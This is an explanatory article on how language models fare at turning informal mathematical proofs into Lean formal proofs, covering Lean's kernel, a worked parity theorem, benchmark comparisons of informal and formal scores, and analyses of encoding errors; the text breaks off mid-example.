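# Finding a Proof and Writing It in a Proof Assistant: Where Language Models Fail

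## How does a proof idea become a proof that a computer can check?

A proof assistant is software that checks every logical step of a mathematical proof. Mathematicians usually write informal proofs, which mix prose with symbols, for other mathematicians to judge. A formal proof puts the argument into something like a programming language, with a strict grammar, and the proof assistant either accepts or rejects it. The best-known proof assistants are Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean. Much of the recent work with language models uses Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started in 2014, according to a beginner's guide from the Berlin research institute ZIB (2024).

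Researchers have been training language models to write formal proofs since about 2020. The attraction is that Lean can check a formal proof without an expert reader. A model can also write pages of plausible mathematics in prose, but an expert has to read them. Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) point out that this reading is slow and that few people can do it, in their paper on *FATE*, a series of algebra problems for testing how well models write formal proofs.

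A model can fail to produce a formal proof for at least two reasons. It may have no correct argument, or it may have one but be unable to write it in Lean. Looking at what Lean requires and working through the proof of one small theorem will help show how different these failures are.

### What Lean checks

Everything in Lean has a type. The number 3, for example, can have the type ℤ, the integers. A statement such as "7 is odd" is also a type, and the objects of that type are its proofs. *Propositions and Proofs*, a chapter of Lean's official tutorial, builds logic from this idea. "If p then q" becomes the type of functions that take a proof of p and return a proof of q, so using a known implication amounts to calling a function. For example, a function that takes a proof of p, then a proof of q, and returns the proof of p is a proof of "p implies that q implies p". Types can also depend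 on particular values, as "a + b is even" depends on a and b. These are called dependent types.

Proving a theorem therefore means constructing an object of the right type, called a proof term, and checking the proof means checking that the term has that type. One component, the kernel, does this checking and, according to Lean's reference manual, nothing else. To do so, it infers the types of expressions, simplifies expressions by computing with them, and tests whether two expressions are equal by definition. The online guide *What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel is kept small because people have to trust its code, but not the much larger system around it.

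A small kernel also makes it feasible for outsiders to write their own checkers. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents a second complete checker for Lean 4, which can verify all of Lean's main library and runs only 20 to 50% slower than the original. A second checker is useful because kernels do have bugs. Lean's developers fixed two in July 2026, and Lean's release notes credit Patrick Hulin with finding one of them with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Either bug could let the kernel accept a proof of a false statement, but by Lean's own account that required deliberately malicious code, which an honest attempt at a theorem would not contain.

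Almost everyone builds long proof terms with tactics, which are commands such as "rewrite using this equation" or "split into cases", rather than writing the terms by hand. *Thinking Machines* (Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen, 2026), a survey of mathematical reasoning by language models, describes a loop in which the user issues a tactic, and the system applies it to the current state of the proof and lists what remains to be shown. Each tactic builds a piece of the proof term. The kernel checks the finished term, so a buggy tactic can waste the user's time but can't establish a false theorem.

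Anyone writing Lean also has to navigate Mathlib, its main library of definitions and proved theorems. The library is large, and Loogle, a search engine for it, finds 330 declarations that mention `Odd`, the predicate for odd numbers.

A Lean user can type `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean accepts the file with a warning. Lean fills the gap with an axiom named `sorryAx`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, so it reveals a `sorry` even when the theorem depends on it only through several other lemmas, as Lean's chapter on validating proofs explains. Benchmarks also use `sorry` to pose problems. Each FATE problem, for example, is a Lean file containing a complete statement followed by a single `sorry`, which the model must replace with a proof.

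### One theorem in three steps

Take the theorem that the sum of two odd integers is even. Before anyone can prove it in Lean, someone has to state it in Lean:

```lean
import Mathlib

theorem odd_add_odd_is_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  sorry
```

The `import` line loads the library. The word after the keyword `theorem` is the theorem's name, which can be anything not already taken. `(a b : ℤ)` introduces two integers. `(ha : Odd a)` is the assumption that a is odd, which the proof can refer to as `ha`, and `hb` is the same assumption about b. The colon before `Even (a + b)` separates the assumptions from that conclusion. Everything after `:=` is the proof, and `by` means that the proof will consist of tactics.

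Statement formalization, the step of writing a theorem's statement in Lean, can go wrong without Lean reporting an error. If someone types ℕ, the natural numbers, where ℤ, the integers, should be, the resulting theorem is still true and has much the same proof, but it no longer covers negative numbers. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor (2026) warn in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a Lean certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. A statement that does is called faithful. *Beyond the Library* (2026), on formalizing research papers, adds that no mechanical test for faithfulness exists, whereas Lean can check proofs mechanically.

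The next step is to find an argument. Since a and b are odd, a = 2k + 1 and b = 2m + 1 for some integers k and m. Then a + b = 2k + 2m + 2 = 2(k + m + 1), which is even. The argument requires little insight beyond spotting the number k + m + 1, and a mathematician would consider the proof complete.

What remains is encoding, turning the correct informal argument into a formal proof of the theorem as stated:

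```lean
theorem odd_add_odd_is_even (a b : ℤ) (ha : Odd a) (hb : Odd b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  use k + m + 1
  rw [hk, hm]
  ring
```

- `obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha` unpacks the assumption that a is odd. In Mathlib `Odd a` means that some k satisfies a = 2 * k + 1, so this line produces the integer k and the equation, under the label `hk`.
- `obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb` does the same for b.
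- `use k + m + 1` supplies the number that will show a + b to be even. The goal turns into `a + b = k + m + 1 + (k + m + 1)`.
- `rw [hk, hm]` rewrites a and b with the two equations. The left side of the goal is now `2 * k + 1 + (2 * m + 1)`.
- `ring` proves the remaining equation by ordinary algebra, and no goals are left.

The Lean version follows the prose closely. The textbook chapter *Parity and divisibility* sets prose and Lean side by side for several similar theorems (for example, if x and y are odd, then x + y + 1 is odd), and they match just as closely. But the third line contains a small mismatch. The prose ended with 2(k + m + 1), which fits the usual definition of an even number, also used in that chapter, as one of the form 2k. Mathlib defines it as one of the form r + r. A mathematician would normally ignore the difference, but the formal proof has to handle it, and here `ring`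 does so automatically.

Without `ring`, the algebra takes more care. Mathlib's own proof of this theorem, reproduced in LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Ring.Parity*, applies the lemma `two_mul` twice to turn 2x into x + x, then calls a tactic that reorders and regroups sums. A beginner can easily get stuck at this point, even with the mathematics finished. McConnell (2020), in *proof basics*, a thread on the Lean users' forum, was proving this theorem for natural numbers and had got as far as `2 * k + 1 + (2 * l + 1) = 2 * k + 2 * l + 2 * 1`. The two sides are clearly equal, but the tactic `ring` failed for him, and another tactic, `simp`, only reordered the terms. He had probably never installed Mathlib, which provides `ring`.

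More generally, Asperti and colleagues point out that even very rigorous prose proofs leave out large amounts of logical detail that a formal proof must contain. Formalizing research mathematics can take an enormous amount of work, because the library may lack definitions and lemmas that the proof relies on, and someone has to build that supporting theory first. According to *Theory-Level Autoformalization* (Min, He and colleagues, 2026), it took 11 years to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture, a single statement about the densest way to pack equal spheres. People had already found a proof when that work began.

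Either of two changes breaks the example. If `use k + m` replaces `use k + m + 1`, the last line has to prove that 2k + 2m + 2 equals 2k + 2m, which is false, so `ring` fails. If the number stays correct but a plausible-sounding lemma that doesn't exist replaces `ring`, Lean stops at the unknown name. A benchmark scores both files as zero, although the first contains a mathematical mistake and the second contains sound mathematics and a mistake about the library.

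Researchers use "autoformalization" for the machine translation of statements, proofs, or both. *SHADOWBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for judging translated statements, notes that work on proofs is mostly called theorem proving. Min and colleagues distinguish the two because a theorem prover may return any valid proof, whereas proof autoformalization must follow a particular informal argument. The difference matters even for the theorem that the sum of two odd numbers is even. Mathlib already contains this theorem as `Odd.add_odd`, so the single line `exact ha.add_odd hb` is a complete proof, but it includes none of the informal argument about k and m.

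### How a model produces the Lean text

The simplest arrangement is whole-proof generation, in which the model receives the statement and writes an entire proof in one go, without feedback from Lean. Jiang and colleagues tested eight models this way, limiting each attempt to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Search works in smaller steps. A program tracks proof states (the goals still open at each point), and the model proposes tactics that might lead from one state to another. Lean applies the tactics, and the program chooses which resulting states to pursue. In *Thoughts on Informal and Formal Reasoning*, the blogger gasstationmanager gives Google DeepMind's AlphaProof as an example and contrasts this approach with treating a proof as a program to write, run and repair.

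Agents, which are language models running in a loop with tools, can repair their proofs as they work. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) tests them on 341 theorems from advanced textbooks and courses. The agents are given the textbook's informal proof and can edit files, run Lean on partial proofs, read the errors and search Mathlib, spending up to $200 per problem. Because an agent could tamper with the theorem, say by redefining one of the objects in it, a separate program inserts the finished proof into a fresh copy of the problem and confirms that it proves the original statement. An independent kernel then checks the proof again.

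The models also differ in training. Specialized provers, such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover, were trained mainly to write formal proofs. General-purpose models, such as OpenAI's o3 or DeepSeek-R1, were trained to do many things, including write Lean. Jiang and colleagues compared five general-purpose models with three specialized provers in 2025. The nine models that Arnal and colleagues evaluated a year later were all general-purpose. These newer models also had tools, so the two comparisons should not be read as a single trend. Set-up can vary independently of training. For example, Goedel-Prover, another specialized prover, has a self-correction mode, but Jiang and colleagues ran it without that mode.

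Scores also depend on how many tries a model gets. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 0.01 and k = 64, this is about 47%, so a model can score well on pass@64, the measure in the FATE tests, even if it succeeds only by occasional luck.

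Extra attempts don't always help this much. Arnal and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol as an agent three times on the same 72 problems, and it solved 43 or 44 in each run. If every attempt had an independent 60% chance of success, the agent would have solved about 67 problems (94%) at least once across the three runs (pass@3). It solved 45. On 69 of the 72 problems, it either succeeded in all three runs or failed in all three.

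### Splitting a formal score into its parts

Jiang and colleagues noticed that every model whose reasoning they could read worked out a full informal proof before it wrote any Lean, without anyone asking it to. That habit makes it possible to divide up the final score. Suppose a benchmark supplies the formal statements, so that statement formalization drops out. Then

F = I·E + (1 − I)·R

where

- F is formal success, the share of problems for which Lean accepts the model's proof;
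- I is the share of problems for which the model has a correct informal argument;
- E is the share of those correct arguments that the model manages to encode;
- R is the success rate on the remaining problems, where the informal argument is wrong or absent.

The formula adds the successes on problems with a correct informal argument to the successes on problems without one. Every problem belongs to one of these two groups, so the formula holds regardless of how models work.

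As an invented example, let I = 0.7, E = 0.05 and R = 0. The model finds a correct argument for 70% of the problems and gets 5% of those arguments into Lean, so F = 0.7 × 0.05 = 3.5%. If it found a correct argument for every problem (I = 1), F would rise only to 5%. If I stayed at 0.7 and E rose to 0.5, F would rise to 35%.

A second model with the numbers swapped, so that I = 0.05 and E = 0.7, rarely has a correct argument but is rather good at Lean. Its score is again 3.5%. Perfect encoding would raise that only to 5%, while perfect insight would raise it to 70%. The two models have the same score but need opposite remedies, so a low formal score alone is not enough to tell which step failed.

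R also need not be zero. Lean has a tactic, `exact?`, that searches the library for a theorem that finishes the proof. In ZIB's guide it finds a one-line proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, and the user needs no argument of their own. An agent may also start from a flawed argument, get an error at the flawed step, and fix the mathematics. If R were 0.1 in the original example, F would rise to 0.035 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 6.5%, and nearly half the successes would come from problems where the model had no valid informal argument. Dividing F by I would then give about 9% for E, when the true value is 5%, so F/I is only an upper limit on E.

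The what-if calculations also need care because E is an average over the problems a model can already solve informally, which are probably the easier ones. A model that found arguments for the other 30% might well encode them less often, which would make even the 5% in the first example optimistic. I and F also have to refer to the same attempts. If graders look at one informal proof per problem while Lean checks 64 formal ones, the model has many more chances to produce a formal proof that passes, and F/I can be far higher than the rate at which it encodes any single argument. Even so, F and I together do a lot to narrow down where a model fails. Lean provides only F, so somebody has to grade the informal proofs to get I.

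## How much better do models score on informal proofs than on formal ones?

A few groups have graded models' informal proofs, or used an easier measure instead, and compared the result with the same model's score in Lean. The informal score is higher in nearly every case, by as much as 89 points out of 100. That difference depends partly on how strictly the graders read, how many attempts each score allows, and whether both scores cover the same problems, so not all of it comes from models failing to write the proof in Lean.

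### Proofs graded by experts

Jiang and colleagues used human graders when they tested models from mid-2025 on FATE, a series of problem sets in abstract and commutative algebra at three levels. FATE-M has 150 textbook exercises, FATE-H has 100 problems at the level of an honors exam or a graduate course, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of a PhD qualifying exam or beyond.

The models reasoned in prose before writing Lean, so the researchers could grade the prose in the same attempts that Lean checked. The graders, who were PhDs and postdoctoral researchers in algebra, first studied a reference proof, then judged the model's mathematics and ignored its Lean code. When an output contained several false starts, they graded the final argument and counted supporting steps from anywhere in the output. They read one attempt per problem from each of four models, while Lean checked 64 attempts per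 problem.

| Model | FATE-H, informal (pass@1) | FATE-H, Lean (pass@64) | FATE-X, informal (pass@1) | FATE-X, Lean (pass@64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71% | 0% | 33% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 39% | 3% | 9% | 0% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 48% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| Kimina-Prover | 35% | 2% | 3% | 0% |

DeepSeek-R1, the only general-purpose model of the four, had a correct argument for 71 of the FATE-H problems but produced no formal proofs. For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra two and a half hours to solve five problems each in prose. They solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems, so DeepSeek-R1 roughly matched them on the first set and beat them on the second. The comparison is loose, since the people had a time limit and the model may have seen solutions to textbook problems in training. Such memorization matters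 little for measuring the drop from informal to formal proofs, because a remembered argument is as good a starting point for a formal proof as a new one.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had 39 correct arguments and 3 formal proofs. Because these counts come from different numbers of attempts, they don't give an exact value for E, the rate at which a model encodes its correct arguments, but they do give an upper bound. Grading the other 63 attempts could only increase the number of problems for which the model had a correct argument at some point, so it encoded an argument for at most 3 of at least 39 such problems, or about 8%. The same calculation gives upper bounds of 4% for Goedel-Prover-V2, 6% for Kimina-Prover and zero for DeepSeek-R1. The rate is lower on a single attempt. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's formal pass@1 on FATE-H was 0.4%, so at best about one in a hundred correct arguments became a Lean proof.

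DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 3 FATE-H problems. It would have solved 8 if it had found a correct argument for every problem and formalized them at the 8% ceiling, and at least 39 if it had formalized every correct argument it already had.

Finding a correct argument was also hard for DeepSeek-Prover-V2. It had none in 61 of its 100 graded attempts, so most attempts failed before the Lean code mattered. Its success rate was still lower for encoding, at about 1%, than for the mathematics, at 39%. But counting failed attempts by their first error would attribute more of them to the mathematics. For DeepSeek-R1, encoding is the weaker step by both measures, since only 29 of its graded attempts went wrong at the mathematics.

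The loss is smaller on easier problems. On the FATE-M exercises, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a correct informal proof 94.7% of the time, but it found a formal proof for 34.7% of the problems within 64 attempts and for 7.4% on a single attempt.

The zeros on FATE-X are weaker evidence than they seem. At an encoding rate of 8%, DeepSeek-Prover-V2's nine correct arguments would yield less than one formal proof, so a zero is about what we'd expect. Only DeepSeek-R1, with 33, had many correct arguments to formalize. Also, 38 of the FATE-X problems use definitions that Mathlib lacks, on average 2.4 per problem. The problem file supplies the definitions, but the model has to prove the basic lemmas about them itself, which is more work than translating an argument.

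### What the FATE scores leave out

Comparing one informal attempt with 64 formal ones understates the gap, because extra attempts improve informal results too. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 5,000 model-written proofs with human verdicts. In one of the paper's experiments, OpenAI's o4-mini wrote eight proofs for each problem and compared them in pairs to pick the best, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 47%. If graders had read all 64 of the FATE attempts, they would presumably have found correct arguments for many more problems.

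The FATE prompt probably understates the gap as well. The models were supposed to be producing Lean when they wrote the prose that the graders read, and that may have distracted them from the mathematics. Jiang and colleagues checked this by running DeepSeek-R1 on FATE-X with three other prompts:

- When the prompt posed the problem in ordinary language and required only a prose proof, 43% of the proofs were correct, against 33% in the main experiment.
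- When the prompt gave the Lean statement but still required only prose, 39% were correct.
- When the prompt required Lean and told the model to write out the informal proof first, 32% were correct.

Most of the drop from 43% to 33% appeared when the model also had to write Lean, and a smaller part came from reading the problem in Lean. The model made only one attempt at each of 100 problems, so the ten-point difference could partly be chance. Still, the FATE informal scores are more likely to understate than overstate what DeepSeek-R1 can prove when it doesn't also have to work in Lean.

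Mistakes that graders overlook, by contrast, exaggerate the gap, because Lean would have rejected the same mistakes. Dekoninck and colleagues had two judges read about a tenth of their proofs, and the judges agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree with probability (1 − p)² + p², which gives p of about 5%. Most of the disagreements arose because a judge had overlooked an error. These proofs were mostly for high-school competition problems, and graduate algebra may well be harder to grade. The FATE graders were also generous in piecing together arguments from scattered remarks. But DeepSeek-Prover-V2's informal score would fall to its formal one only if the graders had been wrong about 36 of the 39 proofs they accepted from it.

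Even a grader who never misses an error accepts proofs that leave things out. Jiang and colleagues describe an omission that their graders did not accept. In a proof about groups with 396 elements, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 counted the elements of several subgroups and added the totals without showing that the subgroups shared only the identity element. The missing step was a difficult and central part of the problem. If it had been routine, a grader could have accepted the proof, but Lean would still have required the step to be proved. A model that can't supply such a routine step counts as failing at encoding, although it could also be said to have failed at a small piece of mathematics. So the size of the gap depends partly on how much detail the graders expect, however carefully they grade.

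### A model as the grader

Newer models show an even wider gap in mathematical analysis, the study of limits, continuity and integrals. *MA-ProofBench* (Pu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 200 analysis theorems, half from undergraduate textbook exercises (Level I) and half from PhD qualifying exams (Level II). Three experts reviewed each Lean statement by translating it back into ordinary mathematics, and at least two had to approve it.

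In this test, three models with public weights wrote informal proofs as a separate task. They received the theorems in ordinary language and wrote one proof of each. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, graded each proof 0, 0.5 or 1, and the informal columns below count only proofs that scored 1. For the formal score, each model had 32 attempts per theorem, without feedback from Lean. Each level has 100 theorems, so every figure is also a percentage.

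| Model | Level I, informal | Level I, Lean (pass@32) | Level II, informal | Level II, Lean (pass@32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 90 | 1 | 75 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 85 | 7 | 66 | 2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 66 | 1 | 42 | 0 |

GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, has the largest gap between informal and formal scores in any of these studies. Its formal pass@1 on Level I was 0.06%, or two successes in 3,200 attempts, both on the same theorem. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking wrote slightly fewer correct informal proofs but proved seven times as many Level I theorems in Lean.

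The true gap could be smaller or larger than measured, depending on how leniently GPT-5.5 graded the informal proofs. Dekoninck and colleagues found that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5, gave the same verdict as human judges on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as two humans agree with each other. This is some evidence that GPT-5.5's grades are reliable, but those were mostly high-school competition problems, and a model could be easier to fool in functional analysis. Even so, leniency cannot explain a gap this large. If half of the proofs that GPT-5.5 passed were wrong, GLM-5.1 would still have 45 correct informal proofs on Level I, compared with one theorem proved in Lean.

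The limit on output length may matter more. Pu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens per attempt, half the limit for the FATE models. A model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before it finishes the Lean code, which would exaggerate the gap.

GPT-5.5 had the best formal scores in the test, 16% on Level I and 5% on Level II, with eight attempts per theorem. Pu and colleagues did not grade its informal proofs, so the gap between its informal and formal scores is unknown. If GPT-5.5 writes informal proofs nearly as well as GLM-5.1, the gap would be about as large as for the other models.

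### Answers instead of proofs

Checking a final answer takes much less work than grading a proof. *MathAdv* (Yuan, Sehwag and colleagues, August 2026) checks final answers, using 321 undergraduate and graduate problems from 13 fields. One problem concerns a random walk that steps up with probability p and down otherwise, and asks for a proof that the average time to hit either of two barriers equals a certain formula. The direct-answer version leaves out the formula and asks the model to find it. A multiple-choice version asks which of five results is most useful for the problem, and the correct choice is the optional stopping theorem.

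| Model | Direct answer | Multiple choice | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 82.88% | 10.62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.7% | 75.00% | 5.31% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58.0% | 51.71% | 10.94% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 RL | 37.0% | 33.90% | 11.25% |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT | 4.9% | 21.23% | 10.62% |

GPT-5.4 and Goedel-Prover-SFT, an early version of Goedel-Prover, have the same score in Lean, but GPT-5.4 answered 64.2% of the direct questions and Goedel-Prover-SFT answered 4.9%. These two models seem to need opposite remedies despite their equal formal scores, though Goedel-Prover-SFT's low score may have another cause. It scored close to chance on the five-option multiple-choice questions, so its training on Lean may have left it bad at answering questions in prose. If so, 4.9% is a poor measure of how much mathematics it can do.

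For the general-purpose models, direct answers probably exaggerate the gap, because a model can reach a right answer by a faulty argument. Dekoninck and colleagues measured this effect on competition problems by requiring a valid proof as well as the right answer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its final-answer accuracy, and OpenAI's o3 lost almost 30%. A 30% loss would lower GPT-5.4's score from 64.2% to about 45%. But the Lean statement of the random-walk theorem includes the formula that the model has to find in the direct-answer version, so the direct question is harder in that respect.

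The two scores also cover different sets of problems. GPT-5.4's percentages are consistent with 52 correct answers out of 81 and 34 Lean proofs out of 320, so about three quarters of the theorems have no direct-answer counterpart. (Yuan and colleagues report that only 298 of the problems have Lean statements, which would make 34 proofs 11.4%.) The mismatch could widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether theorems with a definite quantity to compute are easier or harder to prove in Lean than the rest. In the most extreme case, all 34 Lean proofs would belong to those 81 problems, and GPT-5.4's Lean score on them would be 42%, just below the 45% left after discounting answers with faulty arguments. Both corrections are unlikely to be that large at once, but MathAdv alone is not enough to establish the size of the gap.

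A fourth benchmark, *QuantumLean-Bench*, pairs informal and formal versions of 932 problems from quantum physics, chemistry, computing and related subjects. GPT-5.4 scored 96.1% on the informal versions and 36.1% on the formal ones under strict marking. Each answer is marked 0, 1 or 2, and the formal answers averaged 62.1% of the maximum. If strict accuracy counts only the 2s, about 52% of the formal answers received a 1 and 12% received a 0. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, so the rubric must measure more than whether Lean accepts the proof. As in the other benchmarks, the informal score is higher, but the 36.1% is not comparable with their Lean scores.

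### The PutnamBench comparison

The best-known figures for the gap concern PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates, stated in Lean and other formal languages. The figures do not come from testing one model on both tasks. In *Towards Solving More Challenging IMO Problems via Decoupled Reasoning and Proving*, Liang, Song and colleagues (2025) wrote that informal accuracy exceeds 80% on benchmarks like PutnamBench while formal success stays below 8%. The abstract of a workshop paper, *Decoupling Reasoning from Proving*, repeats the sentence and attributes it only to "recent studies".

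In their introduction, Liang and colleagues credit the figures to Dekoninck and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in June 2025. In that paper, human judges accepted almost 83% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's informal proofs on a subset of 114 PutnamBench problems. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, then the best formal prover, proved fewer than 8% of the problems in PutnamBench as a whole. Liang and colleagues name both models but describe the formal result as covering the same problems as the informal one.

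The comparison uses the best available model for each task, so it does not show how much a single model's score drops from informal to formal proofs. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would probably have scored well below 83% on the informal task, since its informal score on FATE-H was little more than half of DeepSeek-R1's, and its own gap would then be smaller than the quoted figures suggest. Gemini 2.5 Pro's gap could be larger, because it was weaker at writing Lean. It solved 40% of the FATE-M exercises in 64 attempts, against 62.7% for DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

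Dekoninck and colleagues made the formal and informal tasks alike in one respect. Many Putnam problems ask for a value as well as a proof. The Lean statements given to provers can include that value, so the researchers added it to the informal problems too.

The gap also narrowed quickly. A later version of the same paper compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with a newer prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, and the informal advantage falls from more than tenfold to fourfold. In July 2024, Tsoukalas (2024), one of the people behind PutnamBench, told the Lean users' forum that all the methods tested had together solved 1 of the benchmark's 640 problems in Lean. The Lean set has since grown to 672 problems, and several systems now solve all of them. *Aleph prover* (Logical Intelligence, 2026) reports a complete score as of August 25, 2026, at an average of about six hours and $74 per problem. The leaderboard data cited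 in *Numina Fuse* (2026) list five systems at 672 out of 672 by September. In October, *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reported another complete score, in a table that lists older systems such as Seed-Prover 1.5 at 581.

The 8% figure is therefore badly out of date as a measure of formal proving. But the perfect scores come from systems that break proofs into lemmas and run Lean as they work, and a proof that takes six hours is very different from a single attempt. Without that help, the gap between informal and formal scores remained in 2026. *LEAP* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro proved none of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition in 128 direct attempts at each, while several agents proved all 12.

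The FATE and MA-ProofBench scores all come from models that wrote their Lean proofs without seeing error messages. The scores are a fair measure of a single blind attempt, but they exaggerate the gap if used to judge whether a model can encode its arguments at all, since human users of Lean also depend on its error messages. The amount of exaggeration seems to vary with the problems. In MathAdv, GPT-5.4 working inside the coding agent Codex, with access to Lean, proved 21 theorems that it had failed to prove alone. Added to its earlier 34, that makes at most 55 of 320, or 17%, still far below its 64.2% on direct answers.

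## What goes wrong when a correct argument is written in Lean?

When a model has a correct argument but Lean rejects its proof, the code usually contains several kinds of error. Jiang and colleagues had Lean experts read the code from the FATE-H attempts whose prose the graders had accepted, 39 by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 71 by DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the number of attempts with each kind of error.

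| Kind of error | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 (of 39) | DeepSeek-R1 (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or misused Mathlib results | 35 | 70 |
| Weak command of Lean | 36 | 70 |
| Wrong header (the imports and settings at the top of the file) | not counted | 63 |
| Leftover `sorry`, repetition or unmatched brackets | 19 | 18 |
| Departure from the model's own argument | 3 | 0 |

Weak command of Lean covers syntax errors, type errors, and wrong guesses about what a tactic will do. The effect of `simp`, Lean's general simplifier, is very hard to predict without running it, and these models could not run anything. The header errors were frequent, but a wrong import alone probably caused few proofs to fail, because the checking program replaced each file's import lines with `import Mathlib`.

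The same attempt can appear in several rows. Of DeepSeek-Prover-V2's 39 attempts, 35 had a Mathlib error and 36 had a Lean error, so at least 32 had both. Correcting only the Mathlib references would therefore let at most 3 of the 39 proofs pass, and at most 1 of DeepSeek-R1's 71. Jiang and colleagues suggest a search tool that would give models the relevant theorems along with their types. This could help more than correcting the references alone, because a model that sees a theorem's exact form may also write better code around it.

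The last row does the most to locate the failure. The graders accepted the prose, but Lean checks only the code, and the code could have contained different mathematics. The experts found such a departure in just 3 of the 110 attempts. In the other 107, the model was trying to write down an argument that works, so the trouble came after the mathematics. The higher counts can't establish this, because a model with a wrong argument would presumably misremember just as many theorem names. (Finding 0 in 71 is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%.)

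One departure occurred in a proof that sin 1° is algebraic, meaning that it is a root of some polynomial with rational coefficients. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's prose gave a good reason. The complex number e^(iπ/180) is a root of unity, and the sine is a simple combination of that number and its inverse. The Lean code, shortened here, takes another route:

```lean
have h_1 : IsIntegral ℚ (sin (π / 180)) := by
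  -- (steps omitted)
  exact IsIntegral.of_finite ℚ ℝ (sin (π / 180))
have h_2 : IsAlgebraic ℚ (sin (π / 180)) := h_1.isAlgebraic
```

- `h_1` claims that the sine is integral over ℚ, which for the rational numbers amounts to being algebraic.
- The `exact` line justifies this with a theorem that applies only if ℝ is finite-dimensional over ℚ. It isn't. If it were, every real number would be algebraic, including π.
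- `h_2` passes from "integral" to "algebraic", which would be fine if `h_1` had a proof.

No amount of skill with Lean would save this code, although the model had a correct proof a few lines earlier.

### Names that Mathlib doesn't have

*Construction-Verification* (2026), a benchmark of applied mathematics, includes a short failed proof of a theorem about convex hulls. The convex hull of a set C is the smallest convex set that contains C.

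```lean
theorem num_4_P_E (n : ℕ) [NeZero n] (C : Set (Fin n → ℝ)) :
    ⋂ (S : Set (Fin n → ℝ)) (_ : C ⊆ S) (_ : Convex ℝ S), S = convexHull ℝ C := by
  exact (convexHull_eq_sInter C).symm
```

- The first line introduces C, a set of points in n-dimensional space.
- The second line states the theorem. The intersection of all convex sets S that contain C equals the convex hull of C.
- The third line is the entire proof. It cites a library theorem with the same content, and `.symm` swaps the two sides of the equation to match the goal.

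Lean stops at `convexHull_eq_sInter` because no theorem has that name. The theorem is in Mathlib as `convexHull_eq_iInter`. The benchmark's paper treats the failure as a sign that the model relies on memorized patterns and isn't reasoning within the formal system. One wrong letter is weak evidence for that conclusion, since the model correctly guessed that the library would contain such a standard fact.

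Models can also invent names for lemmas that Mathlib lacks, instead of proving them. *LeanCat* (2025), a category theory benchmark, describes this behavior. Correcting the spelling doesn't help in these cases, because the lemma isn't in the library. Jiang and colleagues noticed something similar on FATE-X, where DeepSeek-R1 seldom proved general lemmas about the new definitions in a problem. Error counts tend to mix misnamed lemmas with missing ones. *CAM-Bench* (2026), for example, puts invented names and missing intermediate results in the same category.

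### Sound mathematics in bad Lean

Jiang and colleagues also annotate a longer failure, on a theorem about groups. If a subgroup H of G has index n, so that n shifted copies of H (its cosets) make up G, then H contains a normal subgroup K of G whose index is at most n!. The standard argument lets G permute the n cosets and takes K to be the elements that leave every coset in place. The model's code follows this argument. Two pieces of it are enough to see how it fails:

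```lean
have card_quot : Fintype.card (G ⧸ H) = n := by
  -- (rewrite hH in terms of the number of cosets)
  exact hH
-- (lines omitted)
let K : Subgroup G := MonoidHom.ker ψ
have K_normal : K.Normal := MonoidHom.ker_normal ψ
```

- `card_quot` is the claim that there are n cosets.
- The first comment replaces a line that takes the assumption `hH`, that H has index n, and turns it into a statement about the number of cosets.
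- `exact hH` offers that statement as the proof. A mathematician would see nothing left to do, but Lean rejects the line. The likely reason is that Mathlib has two functions for counting a finite collection, `Fintype.card` and `Nat.card`, and the rewritten assumption uses the other one.
- `let K` defines K as the kernel of ψ, the map from group elements to permutations.
- The last line cites the fact that kernels are normal. Mathlib's name for it is `MonoidHom.normal_ker`, with the two words the other way round.

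Syntax errors can be even further from the mathematics. In an example from Pu and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had to show that a convex set with a nonempty interior has the same closure as its interior. It fixed a point y in the interior and moved other points of the set a little way toward y, which is a correct and complete argument. Then it wrote this line:

```lean
rintro ⟨⟨λ, w⟩, ⟨⟨hλ1, hλ2⟩, hw⟩, rfl⟩
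```

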